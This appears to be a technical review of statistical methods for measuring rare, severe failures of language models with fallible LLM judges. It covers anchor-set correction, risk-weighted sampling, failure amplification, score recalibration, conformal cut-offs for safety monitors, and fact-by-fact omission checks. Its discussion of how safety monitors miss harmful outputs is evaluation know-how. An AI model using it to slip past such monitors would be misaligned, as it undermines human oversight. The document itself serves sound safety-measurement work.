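With few human labels, estimates of recall and the false-alarm rate can be far off. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits these errors with a method called constrained maximum likelihood. The method finds the combination of failure rate, recall and false-alarm rate that best fits all the human and grader labels together, while keeping recall and the false-alarm rate within bounds derived from the human-labelled set.

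Each pair of bounds marks a 75% credible interval, which has a 75% chance of containing the true value, given the labels and no strong prior belief. For example, if the grader caught eight of ten human-labelled failures, the bounds on its recall would be about 60% and 88%. More labels make the bounds tighter. The estimate is somewhat biased when the true value lies outside the bounds, but using them makes it vary less from sample to sample.

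On toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%, roughly as much as adding 10% more human labels would. Grouping outputs by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates separately for each group reduced it by up to about 30%, as much as adding 40% more labels would. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce, and the method has no fixed minimum number of labels.

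A small anchor set is still a weak basis for estimating a rare failure rate. Shen and colleagues prove that when failures are rare, most of the bias comes from errors in the assumed false-alarm rate. At a true failure rate of 1%, such an error biases the estimate 99 times as much as an equal error in recall, as it does with Rogan–Gladen. The basic version of their method also assumes the same recall for mild and severe failures. Grouping by confidence helps with severe failures only if the judge's confidence differs between severe and mild ones. If the judge is confidently wrong about one kind of severe failure, those cases end up in a group where its recall looks high.

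### Sampling where failures are likely

Pinterest's system instead changes which items the grader labels. Existing safety models give each piece of content a risk score, and the system draws a daily sample in which an item's chance of selection is roughly proportional to its views times its risk score. Every item has some chance of selection, including items with no risk score. An LLM labels the sample. The system then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be selected counts one-tenth as much. This removes the sampling bias towards risky content.

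With the same number of labels, Dobi and colleagues found 6 to 11 times as many violations in three policy areas as they did when sampling by views alone. Their system uses 10,000 to 100,000 LLM labels a day for each area, enough to detect typical weekly changes of 5% to 6.5% in the violation rate. Sampling risky content too heavily can widen the interval. In a simulation, an extreme setting made it 2.9 times as wide as the recommended setting did, because a few items with very large weights dominated the result.

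Better sampling doesn't remove the LLM's errors. Before launching a measurement, the team compares the LLM with the majority verdict of three human reviewers, and people then check a random part of each day's sample. The team applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured violation rate. People mostly have to check acceptable content. By the rule of three, showing that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 acceptable items with no false alarms.

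The weighting corrects for mistakes in the risk score, so the estimate is right on average whatever scores severe violations receive. But if the safety models give a severe violation a very low score, it will rarely enter the sample, and when it does, its large weight can make the estimate jump. Before accepting an unusual result, Dobi and colleagues send the items that most influenced it to experts.

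### Making failures more common

The methods described so far need failures to appear in the sample. For a failure that occurs a few times in 100,000 attempts, direct sampling can take hundreds of thousands of outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a small sample can miss. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when sampled once per request, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

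One importance-sampling method estimates rare failure rates with fewer samples by sampling from an unsafe version of the model. It creates this version by adding a direction associated with harmful answers to the model's activations. Each harmful answer is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe version, so an answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the unsafe version counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

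The method needs no human labels because it treats a judge's verdicts as correct. It therefore estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, including false alarms. If a judge wrongly flagged one acceptable answer in 10,000, a request with 10,000 acceptable answers would have a 63% chance of at least one flag. The judge's false-alarm rate can't be that high for every model, since it flagged no answers to 82% of the requests given to Olmo 3 7B. But for rates this low, people should read the flagged answers.

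Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use the safety training itself to make failures more common. They start with a model before and after fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer, such as writing code that leaks information about a password. The difference between the two models' token probabilities shows what the fine-tuning changed, and reversing that change by larger and larger amounts brings the failure back. An unlabelled scan finds a setting where failures are common but haven't yet levelled off. The researchers then label 1,024 outputs at that setting and extrapolate:

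target rate = amplified rate × e^(−slope × distance)

The distance is how far the amplified setting lies from the model of interest. The slope is how quickly the logarithm of the failure rate changes over that distance, and it can be estimated from the token probabilities of the sampled failures. In one example, 124 of the 1,024 outputs (12%) failed at a distance of 5.5 from the fine-tuned model. With a slope of 1.5, the fine-tuned model's estimated failure rate would be about 3 in 100,000. A 10% error in that slope would change the estimate by a factor of about 2.3.

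Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, at rates down to a few in 100,000. The worst misses were on longer code, where one estimate was about an eighth of the direct rate and another was five times too high. Importance sampling did worse when the amplified model failed in different ways from the original. In one task, none of the original model's known failures appeared in the amplified sample. Importance sampling gave about 1% of the correct rate on that task, while extrapolation was 31% too high.

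Reichherzer and colleagues identified failures with a parser or executable tests, so they needed no human labels, but they didn't test the method with a fallible LLM judge. All their results come from Qwen3 8B and short coding tasks. Extrapolation assumes that the failure rate keeps changing at the same pace between the amplified model and the original. Importance sampling assumes that the amplified sample includes the kinds of failure that matter in the original. Neither assumption is safe for a severe failure that the amplified model rarely produces. An auditor also can't check which failures are missing from the amplified sample without the large direct sample that the method is meant to avoid.

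*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model, not the altered one. It uses signals from inside the model to identify partly written outputs that seem likely to end in failure, and regularly moves more of the sampling budget to them. The method loses its advantage on any kind of severe failure that those signals don't respond to.

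## Can recalibrating the scores restore the tails?

Recalibration usually brings a grader's scores closer to human scores on average, but it rarely restores the lowest scores to the outputs that deserve them. Post-hoc calibration gives every output with the same grader score the same corrected score, so it can't separate a severe failure from a milder one that the grader scored the same. Methods that predict the average human score can narrow the range further. To catch severe failures, it is better to estimate how likely they are at each grader score and set the cut-off accordingly.

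### Four kinds of correction

Suppose people score 1,000 outputs, giving a 1 to ten severe failures, a 3 to 190 outputs and a 4 to the other 800. An automated grader gives a 2 to all ten severe failures and to 90 of the outputs that people scored 3, and a 4 to the rest. It never gives a 1, but all the severe failures are among the 100 outputs it scored lowest.

The simplest correction is linear rescaling:

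corrected score = a + b × grader score

There are two common ways to choose a and b. Least squares minimises the average squared error against the human scores, which makes b equal to the correlation times the human standard deviation divided by the grader's. In the example, b is 0.54 and a grader score of 2 becomes 2.8. The other method matches the average and standard deviation of the human scores, which drops the correlation from the formula for b, and the same score becomes 2.3.

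Isotonic regression doesn't assume a straight line. It looks for the mapping g with the smallest squared error, on the condition that a higher grader score never gets a lower corrected score:

minimise the sum of (human score − g(grader score))², where g never decreases

The procedure averages the human scores at each grader score and merges neighbouring groups wherever the average falls as the grader score rises. If equal numbers of outputs graded 1, 2 and 3 had human averages of 2.5, 2.1 and 3.4, the first two groups would both get 2.3. In the main example, the outputs graded 2 have a human average of (10 × 1 + 90 × 3) / 100, so a 2 becomes 2.8 again.

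Quantile matching lines up percentiles instead of averages:

corrected score = H⁻¹(G(grader score))

G gives the share of the grader's scores at or below a given score, and H⁻¹ gives the human score at that percentile. The grader's 2s make up the bottom 10% of its scores. Human 1s make up only the bottom 1% of human scores, and the human score at the 10th percentile is 3, so every grader score of 2 becomes a 3.

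With learned cut-points, the analyst divides the grader's scores into bands and assigns each band a level on the human scale:

corrected score = 1 + number of cut-points below the grader's score

The analyst can place the cut-points to maximise any measure of agreement. In the example, QWK is highest (0.66) if the 2s stay at 2, and falls to 0.58 if they become 3s or 0.56 if they become 1s.

| Correction | A 2 becomes | A 4 becomes | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error | Error on the ten severe failures |
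|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +1.0 |
| Linear, least squares | 2.8 | 3.9 | 0.21 | 0.12 | +1.8 |
| Linear, matched spread | 2.3 | 3.9 | 0.21 | 0.15 | +1.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 2.8 | 3.9 | 0.21 | 0.12 | +1.8 |
| Quantile matching | 3 | 4 | 0.12 | 0.14 | +2.0 |
| Cut-points, highest QWK | 2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | +1.0 |

No method outputs a 1, and most move the severe failures further from the correct score. The 90 milder outputs outnumber the ten severe ones, so a correction that suits the whole group is wrong for the severe failures. Quantile matching could reproduce the human distribution exactly by changing ten of the tied 2s, chosen at random, to 1s, but on average only one of those ten would be a severe failure.

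Flagging every output the grader scores 2 catches all ten failures at 10% precision, without recalibration. But if the operator flags scores of 2 or below and then switches to isotonically calibrated scores without moving the cut-off, recall falls from 100% to zero.

The example also assumes that people have scored all 1,000 outputs. A random anchor set of 100 has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten severe failures, and then nothing in the data shows that any output deserves a 1. One remedy is to have people score more of the outputs that the grader scored low. This doesn't bias isotonic regression, which averages within each grader score, but it distorts quantile matching unless the analyst reweights the anchors. Adding known failures to the anchor set is riskier. If the additions made severe failures half of the anchors graded 2, isotonic regression would convert a grade of 2 to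 2.0 instead of 2.8, and the analyst would greatly overestimate how often a 2 signals a severe failure.

### Why fitting the average narrows the range

Least-squares calibration shrinks the scores in proportion to how poorly the grader tracks the human scores. After a linear fit, the spread ratio equals the correlation, and the score slope equals the correlation squared. For the median model in the 1,000-essay study, with a correlation of 0.53, the effect would be:

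| Correction | Spread ratio | Score slope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Linear, least squares | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Linear, matched spread | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The usual correction would compress this grader's scores further, because pulling uncertain scores toward the mean minimises squared error. Matching the spread avoids this compression but increases squared error. Neither correction changes which essays the grader ranks lowest.

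Quantile matching uses the two sets of scores but not which human score belongs to which output, as Morandi (2026) points out in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*. An analyst could shuffle the human scores among the anchors and get the same correction. Even a grader that assigned scores at random could end up with the full human range, including the right number of 1s, but almost all of those 1s would be on the wrong outputs.

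### What the comparisons found

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) is the broadest comparison, testing 17 correction methods on five datasets of AI-written answers, summaries and dialogue replies. The study used four main LLM judges, including GPT-5 and the open-weight Kimi K3, and a five-point scale throughout. The researchers fitted each correction on part of the data and tested it on the remaining 30%. They prefer a form of quantile matching that updates after each new human score.

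The table shows how the median result changed relative to the uncorrected scores. The distribution gap is the average distance scores would have to move for the grader's distribution to match the human one.

| Correction | Mean absolute error | Distribution gap | Exact agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | 31% lower | 28% smaller | 31% higher |
| Linear regression | 28% lower | 1% smaller | 35% higher |
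| Isotonic regression | 26% lower | 9% larger | 35% higher |
| Platt scaling (an S-shaped curve) | 20% lower | 11% larger | 31% higher |

All four methods reduced the error, but only quantile matching made the overall score distribution much more similar to the human one. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling made it less similar, as expected from methods that pull uncertain scores toward the average.

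Quantile matching also had the lowest mean absolute error of the four, but a low average can hide large errors on severe failures. In the worked example, quantile matching cuts the mean absolute error from 0.20 to 0.12 because most outputs graded 2 deserve a 3, but the same adjustment leaves all ten severe failures rated two points too high. Subasic and colleagues don't report errors separately for each human score, so their results could have the same problem.

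The median rank correlation with human scores was 0.494 before and after calibration. A correction that preserves the order of the outputs therefore doesn't help an operator who reviews a fixed share of the lowest-scoring ones, and new ties can make the selection less precise.

Using more human scores helped only slightly. Methods fitted in one go had 4.3% less error with the whole calibration pool than with a tenth of it. For methods that update as they go, stopping after 200 anchors was about as good as continuing to the end. A few human scores may therefore be enough to improve the average, but 200 random anchors would contain only about two examples of a failure that occurs once in a hundred outputs.

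The type of task mattered more than the correction method. No correction worked well on BiGGen Bench, where each item has its own rubric. The same grader score can mean different things under different rubrics, and a single mapping has to average over those differences. Subasic and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each task or rubric, but that would leave even fewer severe examples for fitting each correction.

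On average across methods, calibration also closed 84% of the gap in mean absolute error between gpt-oss-20b and GPT-5, leaving the smaller model 0.023 points behind. A developer could reasonably use the cheaper judge to track average quality, but this result doesn't show that it catches as many severe failures as GPT-5.

### When a more flexible curve helps

Morandi tested whether a more flexible correction is worth the extra data it needs. He compared linear calibration with a neural flow, a small neural network that learns a smooth curve from grader scores to reference scores. He simulated a judge by applying a formula to GPT-4's ratings of 1,700 AI answers. The formula made the scores about 0.7 points too low on average, pulled them closer together, and added a bend that linear calibration can't correct.

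| Correction | Anchors | Mean absolute error | Mismatch with the reference distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.738 | 0.156 |
| Linear | 100 | 0.356 | 0.031 |
| Linear | 1,500 | 0.359 | 0.037 |
| Neural flow | 100 | 0.340 | 0.058 |
| Neural flow | 1,500 | 0.320 | 0.026 |

The mismatch here is a divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical. The linear method stopped improving after 100 anchors, while the flow kept improving with more because it could fit the bend. Morandi concludes that linear calibration is better for small anchor sets and the flow for large ones.

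The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The table comes from a single run. When Morandi repeated the linear method with 50 different random splits and noise patterns, its average mismatch with 100 anchors was 0.060, about the same as the flow's 0.058. He didn't repeat the flow, so it's unclear whether the linear method has any real advantage with a small anchor set.

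The experiment was also easier than real grading. The fake judge's scores had a correlation of about 0.89 with the reference scores, and its main faults came from a known formula. Most of a real grader's error may come from misjudging individual outputs, which a better curve can't correct. Both sets of scores came from the same GPT-4 ratings, so the test doesn't show how well either method recovers human scores.

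Morandi also suggests treating a fitted slope b below about 0.3 as a warning sign, arguing that the grader then hardly tracks human scores and no correction will help. A low b does deserve attention, but it can also occur when the grader's scores are more spread out than human scores. A grader with a correlation of 0.6 and twice the human spread would have a b of 0.3, and its scores would still contain useful information. The correlation is a more direct check of whether a grader tracks human scores.

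### How calibration can hide low scores

A hospital study shows how much correcting scores can change the apparent number of dangerous outputs. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to diagnose 300 patients from a public hospital in South Africa. Three LLM judges scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5 against those of expert panels. The judges were about one point stricter than the experts, so the researchers used 330 expert ratings to correct the judges' scores with isotonic regression.

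The correction removed the average difference, but it also narrowed the spread of results. Average scores varied by 29% from best to worst before calibration and by 13% afterwards. Bassett and colleagues attribute this to the ceiling, because isotonic regression raised the scores but couldn't raise any above 5. Ordinary regression shrinkage probably contributed too. The judges' rank correlations with the experts ranged from 0.52 to 0.68, and a least-squares fit narrows the scores more when agreement is weaker.

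The change was larger at the bottom of the scale. In the summary of safety risks, 352 of the ten models' 2,734 diagnoses (13%) scored below 2 before calibration. After calibration, 28 (1%) scored below 2.5. The rates for individual models fell from 10–18% to 0–2%, and GPT-5 Mini went from 28 low-scoring cases to none.

Part of this drop comes from the choice of cut-off. The calibrated scores were about a point higher, so 2.5 on the new scale roughly matched 1.5 on the old one, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of the 352 low scores were probably also too harsh. But the published figures don't show how many of the diagnoses that experts considered dangerous still scored below the cut-off after calibration. A hospital that saw only the calibrated rates might conclude that dangerous advice was almost absent, when the regression and the cut-off had kept most of the cases from being counted.

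Moving the cut-off along with the scores is safer. If a score of 2 becomes 2.8, flagging everything at or below 2.8 keeps the same outputs flagged. The corrected average is still useful for comparing the model with a human standard.

### Calibrating the essay scores

Rangel and Davalos tested calibration on the same 1,000 essays whose scores were severely compressed when models graded them without examples. They repeatedly drew between 25 and 400 essays as anchors, learned cut-points from them, and scored the remaining essays. The table gives the averages over 40 random draws of 100 anchors. Large errors are those of two points or more.

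| Scoring method | QWK | Essays scored 5 or 6 by people that also got a 5 or 6 | Essays scored 1 by people that also got a 1 | Large errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, no correction | 0.575 | 9% | 21% | 6.6% |
| Best model with cut-points | 0.538 | 53% | 54% | 19.6% |
| Average of three best models with cut-points | 0.621 | 49% | 52% | 10.2% |
| Essay length alone | 0.688 | 58% | 35% | 6.1% |
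| Three best models plus length | 0.758 | 71% | 45% | 3.2% |

Cut-points restored scores at the ends of the scale. With them, the best model identified almost six times as many of the strongest essays and more than twice as many of the weakest. But it also made three times as many large errors, and its QWK fell.

Many of the new extreme scores went to the wrong essays. With cut-points, the model gave a 1, 5 or 6 to 32% of the essays, while people gave those scores to 15%. Together with the recall figures, these percentages imply that only about a quarter of the model's extreme scores went to essays that belonged at that end of the scale. Without correction, the model gave far fewer extreme scores, but roughly three-quarters of them were right.

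One reason is that the model gave whole-number scores. If it gives a 2 to both very weak and fairly weak essays, a cut-point must move all of them or none. Averaging three models' scores produces intermediate values such as 2.33, which allow more possible cut-points. This roughly halved the large errors while keeping most of the gain in recall.

Adding essay length worked much better, because length helps to separate essays that the models scored the same. In one draw, the fitted formula was:

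combined score = −6.91 + 0.57 × average model score + 1.39 × log(number of words)

All three models gave one 610-word essay a 3. The formula raised this to about 3.7, which was above three of the five cut-points, so the final score was 4. People had given the essay a 5. A short essay with the same three scores would have scored lower.

The combined method also worked fairly well on new writing topics, with an average QWK of 0.74 when Rangel and Davalos fitted it on six topics and tested it on the seventh. On the topic with the longest essays, however, its QWK was only 0.63, compared with 0.70 for the best model without correction, because length was related to score differently there. They advise against using length in consequential decisions, since doing so partly reproduces the raters' habits and would reward padding.

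The top of the scale remains uncertain even in this experiment. The whole sample has only ten 6s, so a set of 100 anchors contains one on average and often none, which leaves almost no evidence for placing the cut-point between 5 and 6.

### Is calibration really the limit?

Rangel and Davalos conclude that grading without examples is "limited by calibration, not model capacity". Their results contradict this if it means that the models rank the essays well and err only in how they use the scale. Cut-points alone made the best model worse with 100 anchors, and with 400 they raised its QWK only from 0.590 to 0.601. The average of the three best models reached only 0.643.

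QWK can't exceed the ordinary correlation between two sets of scores, so stretching the median model's scores could raise its QWK only from 0.48 to roughly 0.53. That would close about a fifth of the gap between the model's QWK and the QWK between human raters, and closing the rest would require ordering the essays better.

The large improvement came from essay length, which is new information rather than a new way of reading the models' scores. The claim that the models lacked calibration can still reasonably be defended in a broader sense. If the models follow the rubric on length more closely than the raters do, the anchors supply the raters' own standard.

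The evidence on model capacity is mixed as well. Among the 18 open-weight models, size was only weakly related to agreement, which supports Rangel and Davalos's advice to spend money on human scores before buying a larger model. But on the 50-essay subset, Claude Fable 5.1 roughly matched the agreement between human raters without calibration, while the best open-weight model reached only 0.610. The intervals overlap, so this only hints that stronger models can close the gap without calibration. Ormerod and Kehat's fine-tuned models did better still, but models learn both the scale and the ordering from fine-tuning, so the results don't show which one was missing before.

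Recalibrating scores for severe failures requires an additional signal. Length worked for essays, but a harmful answer may be long or short, so an operator would need a different signal to distinguish dangerous outputs from others with the same grader score.

### Estimating the chance of a severe failure

Two groups of outputs can have the same corrected average but very different risks. Suppose each output in one group has a 10% chance of deserving a 1 and a 90% chance of deserving a 3, while each output in the other has a 20% chance of deserving a 2 and an 80% chance of deserving a 3. The expected score is 2.8 in both groups, but only the first has a risk of severe failures.

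The analyst can avoid this by calibrating to a different target. Instead of predicting the human score, the mapping predicts whether people would call the output a severe failure, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling both work with this kind of label, though the predicted risk should now fall as the grader's score rises. Platt scaling uses the formula:

chance of severe failure = 1 / (1 + e^−(A × grader score + B))

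The anchors determine A and B. In the worked example, isotonic regression gives a 10% chance of severe failure for outputs graded 2 and a 0% chance for those graded 4.

The operator can then choose a cut-off by cost. If a human reviewer would catch the failure, reviewing an output is worthwhile when:

chance of severe failure × cost of a missed failure > cost of a review

If an output scored 2 has a 10% chance of being a severe failure, the operator should review the 2s whenever missing a failure is worse than doing ten reviews. Among 100 such outputs, about ten would be severe failures. If missing one is as bad as doing 50 reviews, ignoring all the 2s is as bad as doing 500 reviews, while checking them takes only 100. If missing one is only as bad as doing five reviews, ignoring them is better. This works even if the grader never gives a 1, so compression doesn't matter as long as the severe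 failures are concentrated in some range of its scores.

The estimated chances of severe failure become unreliable when such failures are rare and very harmful. None of the 900 outputs graded 4 was a severe failure, but by the rule of three, their true failure rate could be as high as 0.33%. If catching one severe failure is worth 1,000 reviews, the operator should review any group with a failure rate above 0.1%. The 4s may be such a group, so the operator would need more anchors, or a second grader that makes different mistakes, to justify passing them unread.

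### Cut-offs with a guarantee

A mapping that is accurate on average can still perform badly at a particular cut-off. *ConformalGuard* (2026) points out that isotonic regression and temperature scaling (which makes a model's probabilities more or less extreme) do not guarantee the false-alarm rate at a chosen cut-off when the anchor set is limited. Conformal methods provide such guarantees by using labelled examples to choose the cut-off, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution.

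The version most relevant here, which *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) introduced, can limit the share of severe failures that a grader misses. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, apply it to monitors that raise an alarm when a safety score falls below a cut-off. The analyst collects n severe failures, looks at how the grader scored them, and picks the lowest cut-off for which:

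(number missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target miss rate

The added 1 allows for the next failure being harder to detect than any in the sample. If the cut-off catches all n failures, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so a 5% target requires at least 19 severe examples. With one miss, the target requires at least 39. The worked example has only ten severe failures, so the best possible guarantee is 1/11, or 9.1%, even if the cut-off catches them all.

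This guarantee holds on average over all the sets of examples the analyst might have drawn, so the cut-off from any one set may still have too high a miss rate. If the analyst sets a cut-off that only just catches all 19 examples, and the grader's scores are fine enough to avoid ties, there is a 38% chance that the cut-off's true miss rate is above 5% and a 14% chance that it is above 10%.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that keeps the miss rate below the target with a chosen level of confidence, but it needs more examples. The table shows how many severe failures an analyst needs if the cut-off catches every one. The last column uses a simpler formula from *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026). That formula was designed for errors among the outputs a system releases, but it can also be applied to missed failures.

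| Target miss rate | Guarantee on average | Stricter version, 95% confidence | Simpler formula, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 185 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 738 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 18,445 |

Even the smallest of these numbers can be expensive to collect when severe failures are rare.

The guarantee limits only how many severe failures are missed, and an unreliable grader meets it by flagging almost everything. Suppose an analyst has 19 severe examples, and the grader scores 18 of them as 2 and the last as 4. To catch all 19, the analyst has to flag every output scored 4 or lower, which in the worked example means sending all 1,000 outputs to a reviewer. In tests on maths problems, Schirmer and colleagues kept the miss rate near its target, but low targets led to high false-alarm rates.

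When they limited false alarms instead, the quality of the underlying score made a large difference. A monitor trained for the specific task caught nearly all the harmful outputs in one dataset. On another, a general safety classifier called Llama Guard caught less than 80% of the successful attacks. Limiting false alarms requires labelled examples only of acceptable outputs, which are easy to find, but this method doesn't guarantee a limit on how many severe failures get through.

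In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an LLM judge gives a verdict only when it is confident enough. Otherwise it searches the web for evidence, and if it is still unsure, it refers the case to a person. The method guarantees a limit on the share of the judge's verdicts that are wrong, but not on the share of severe failures it misses. If 1% of the outputs are severe failures, the judge could confidently pass every one of them and still meet a 5% limit.

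*Taming Variability* (2025) accounts for severity by limiting the average badness of a system's outputs, counting withheld outputs as zero. This method has a similar weakness when failures are rare. If a severe failure counts as 1, a good output counts as 0, and 1% of outputs are severe failures, releasing everything gives an average of 0.01. The limit must be well below 0.01 to force the system to withhold anything, and a limit of 0.001 requires at least 999 labelled outputs.

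All these methods also assume that future cases resemble the labelled ones. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this condition formally as exchangeability, which means that the order of the old and new cases carries no information. Planted failures that are easier to spot than natural ones break this condition, and so does a new kind of failure that appears after the analyst sets the cut-off. In either case, the true miss rate can be far above the target even though the calculation was correct.

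## Which changes to the grading itself catch more severe failures?

Rescaling can't separate a severe failure from a mediocre output with the same score, so catching more severe failures requires giving the grader new information or a different task. Scored examples and fuller evidence are two kinds of new information, and each helped in some of the tests described earlier. The best-tested change to the task is having the judge check one fact at a time instead of rating the whole output. In a study of clinical notes, this caught roughly three to four times as many omissions as ordinary judging, but still missed most of them. Rules that stop good qualities from offsetting a fatal fault also make sense, but they can't help with a fault the grader never notices.

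### Checking one fact at a time

A missing fact is hard for a judge to find because there is no text to point to. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this difficulty in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* by building 500 pairs of notes from medical consultations. Each pair had one complete note and one copy with a single error. The copy lacked a fact from the consultation, such as a drug allergy, in 298 pairs and contained an added or altered fact in the other 202. The main tests used 495 of the pairs.

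The eight judge designs covered every combination of three choices: whether the judge checked only that the transcript supported the note or also that the note was complete, whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times. Discrimination in this study is the share of pairs in which the judge scored the faulty note lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 (on Ghafouri's measure, guessing gives 0). Discrimination ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

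In real use, a judge grades a note without a complete version to compare it with. Under this condition, the best scoring design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. The two designs that gave yes/no verdicts on completeness flagged 40–42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the complete notes.

Fox and colleagues tried the usual remedies, but none produced a usable detector, which they define as one that beats chance with a false-alarm rate of 10% or less. Asking about completeness, asking for a score and asking eight times each raised discrimination by only 0.04 to 0.05 on average. Explicitly telling another judge to report omissions raised its recall from 13.1% to 25.6% without adding false alarms, but its false-alarm rate was already 12.1%. An automatic prompt optimiser found rewrites that scored better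 on the notes used to select them, but on new notes discrimination changed by −0.023 for one grader and +0.004 for another.

Two methods that list the facts and then check them did better. The first, a pipeline of several model calls, lists the important facts from the transcript without seeing the note, grades how serious it would be to lose each one, and checks whether the note contains it. It flags the note if any critical fact is missing. The second is a single prompt from an early run of the optimiser that has the judge list and check the facts in one call. It became useful only when the researchers let the model reason at length before answering. They then flagged any note it scored below 10 out of 10.

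| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All omissions caught | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions caught | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| Less severe omissions caught | 8.5% | 13.4% |
| Omissions caught when the note restates the fact elsewhere | 0% | 7.0% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

Both methods caught critical omissions far more often than less severe ones. The pipeline was designed to do this, but even the best of the eight ordinary designs discriminated better on critical omissions (0.68) than on peripheral ones (0.57). If one note in ten lacked a fact, about half of the pipeline's flags and 40% of the single prompt's flags would be correct.

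Most of the pipeline's gain seems to come from asking a closed question about each fact. On a held-out subset, an ordinary judge's discrimination on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63 when it was given the list of facts but still asked for one overall score. Letting the judge reason at length without the list instead raised it to 0.67. A simpler version of the pipeline, which asked whether each fact was present, reached 0.79.

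That last figure weakens the case for the single prompt, which also reached 0.67. The prompt's advantage may come from the extra reasoning rather than the listing, since Fox and colleagues didn't rule this out by testing whether an ordinary prompt with the same reasoning time would allow an equally good cut-off.

The pipeline is also worse than ordinary judges at detecting invented facts, because adding an invented fact doesn't remove any of the listed ones. An operator who cares about both kinds of error needs to run an ordinary judge alongside it.

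The advantage shrank on real notes. The researchers ran both methods on 261 notes from commercial products, 87 of which had a verified omission. At its original cut-off, the single prompt flagged 85.1% of these, but also 44.2% of the notes with no verified fault. With a new cut-off, it caught 32.2% with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, while the best ordinary design caught 29.9% with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier verification missed.

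### Agreeing on what counts as severe

The pipeline's rule depends on knowing which facts are critical, and models disagree about that without guidance. When two unguided models graded the same 171 details, their Cohen's kappa was 0.18. (Cohen's kappa works like QWK but counts all disagreements equally.) With a written rubric, two models reached 0.66 on 683 details.

Graders using the rubric classify each detail by what would happen if the note contained the error. The detail is critical if the next clinician might act differently or the patient would lose a safeguard such as an allergy warning. It is supporting if the error would only weaken the note as a record, and peripheral otherwise. A grader who is unsure between two levels picks the lower one.

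The rise from 0.18 to 0.66 overstates the rubric's effect, because the pair of models and the set of details also changed. Under the original, harder way of matching details, agreement with the rubric was 0.50 to 0.56, still a large improvement.

Agreement between models doesn't show that their grades are right. The rubric made one model grade more severely, raising the share of details it rated critical from 51% to 64%. An independent clinician who blind-graded 12 findings with the rubric matched nine of the grades exactly and was one level away on the other three. But a physician on the research team who re-graded ten facts that the pipeline had rated critical agreed on only one at first. After an unblinded review of the context, the physician agreed on six and considered all ten clinically important.

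Such checks are rare. In their review of 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges, Li and colleagues found none that tested severity calibration.

### Stopping good qualities from hiding a fatal fault

Suppose a judge rates medical answers from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity, tone and safety. One answer is excellent apart from a tenfold dosing error, so it gets four 5s and a 1 for safety. Another is mediocre but harmless and gets a 3 on everything.

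| Scoring rule | Dangerous answer | Mediocre answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Safety counts double | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Safety has half the total weight | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total capped at 1 if safety gets a 1 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Same cap, but the judge gives safety a 2 | 4.4 | 3.0 |
| Same cap, but the judge misses the error | 5.0 | 3.0 |

An average ranks the dangerous answer lower only if safety carries more than half the weight. The cap ranks it lower whatever the weights, but only if the judge triggers the cap. That won't happen if the judge misses the error, or if it detects the error but compresses its scores and gives safety a 2.

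A separate yes/no question, such as whether the advice could cause serious harm, avoids the compression problem because the judge doesn't have to use the bottom of a scale. *The Confident Liar* (2026), which scores the reasoning of models in a debate, has a rule of this kind. The judge rates three qualities from 1 to 3, and a separate flag for severe failures, such as invented evidence, sets the total to 0. *CAP* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse websites, applies the same idea to many items at once:

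score = 0 if any critical item fails; otherwise, the average of the non-critical items

Every critical item adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly fails each of 20 critical items 1% of the time, and these mistakes are independent, 18% of perfect outputs will score 0. The clinical-note pipeline had the same problem when Fox and colleagues let it flag notes for missing supporting facts as well as critical facts. Recall rose from 24.6% to 59.0%, but false alarms rose from 2.7% to 35.7% because good notes often leave out supporting facts.

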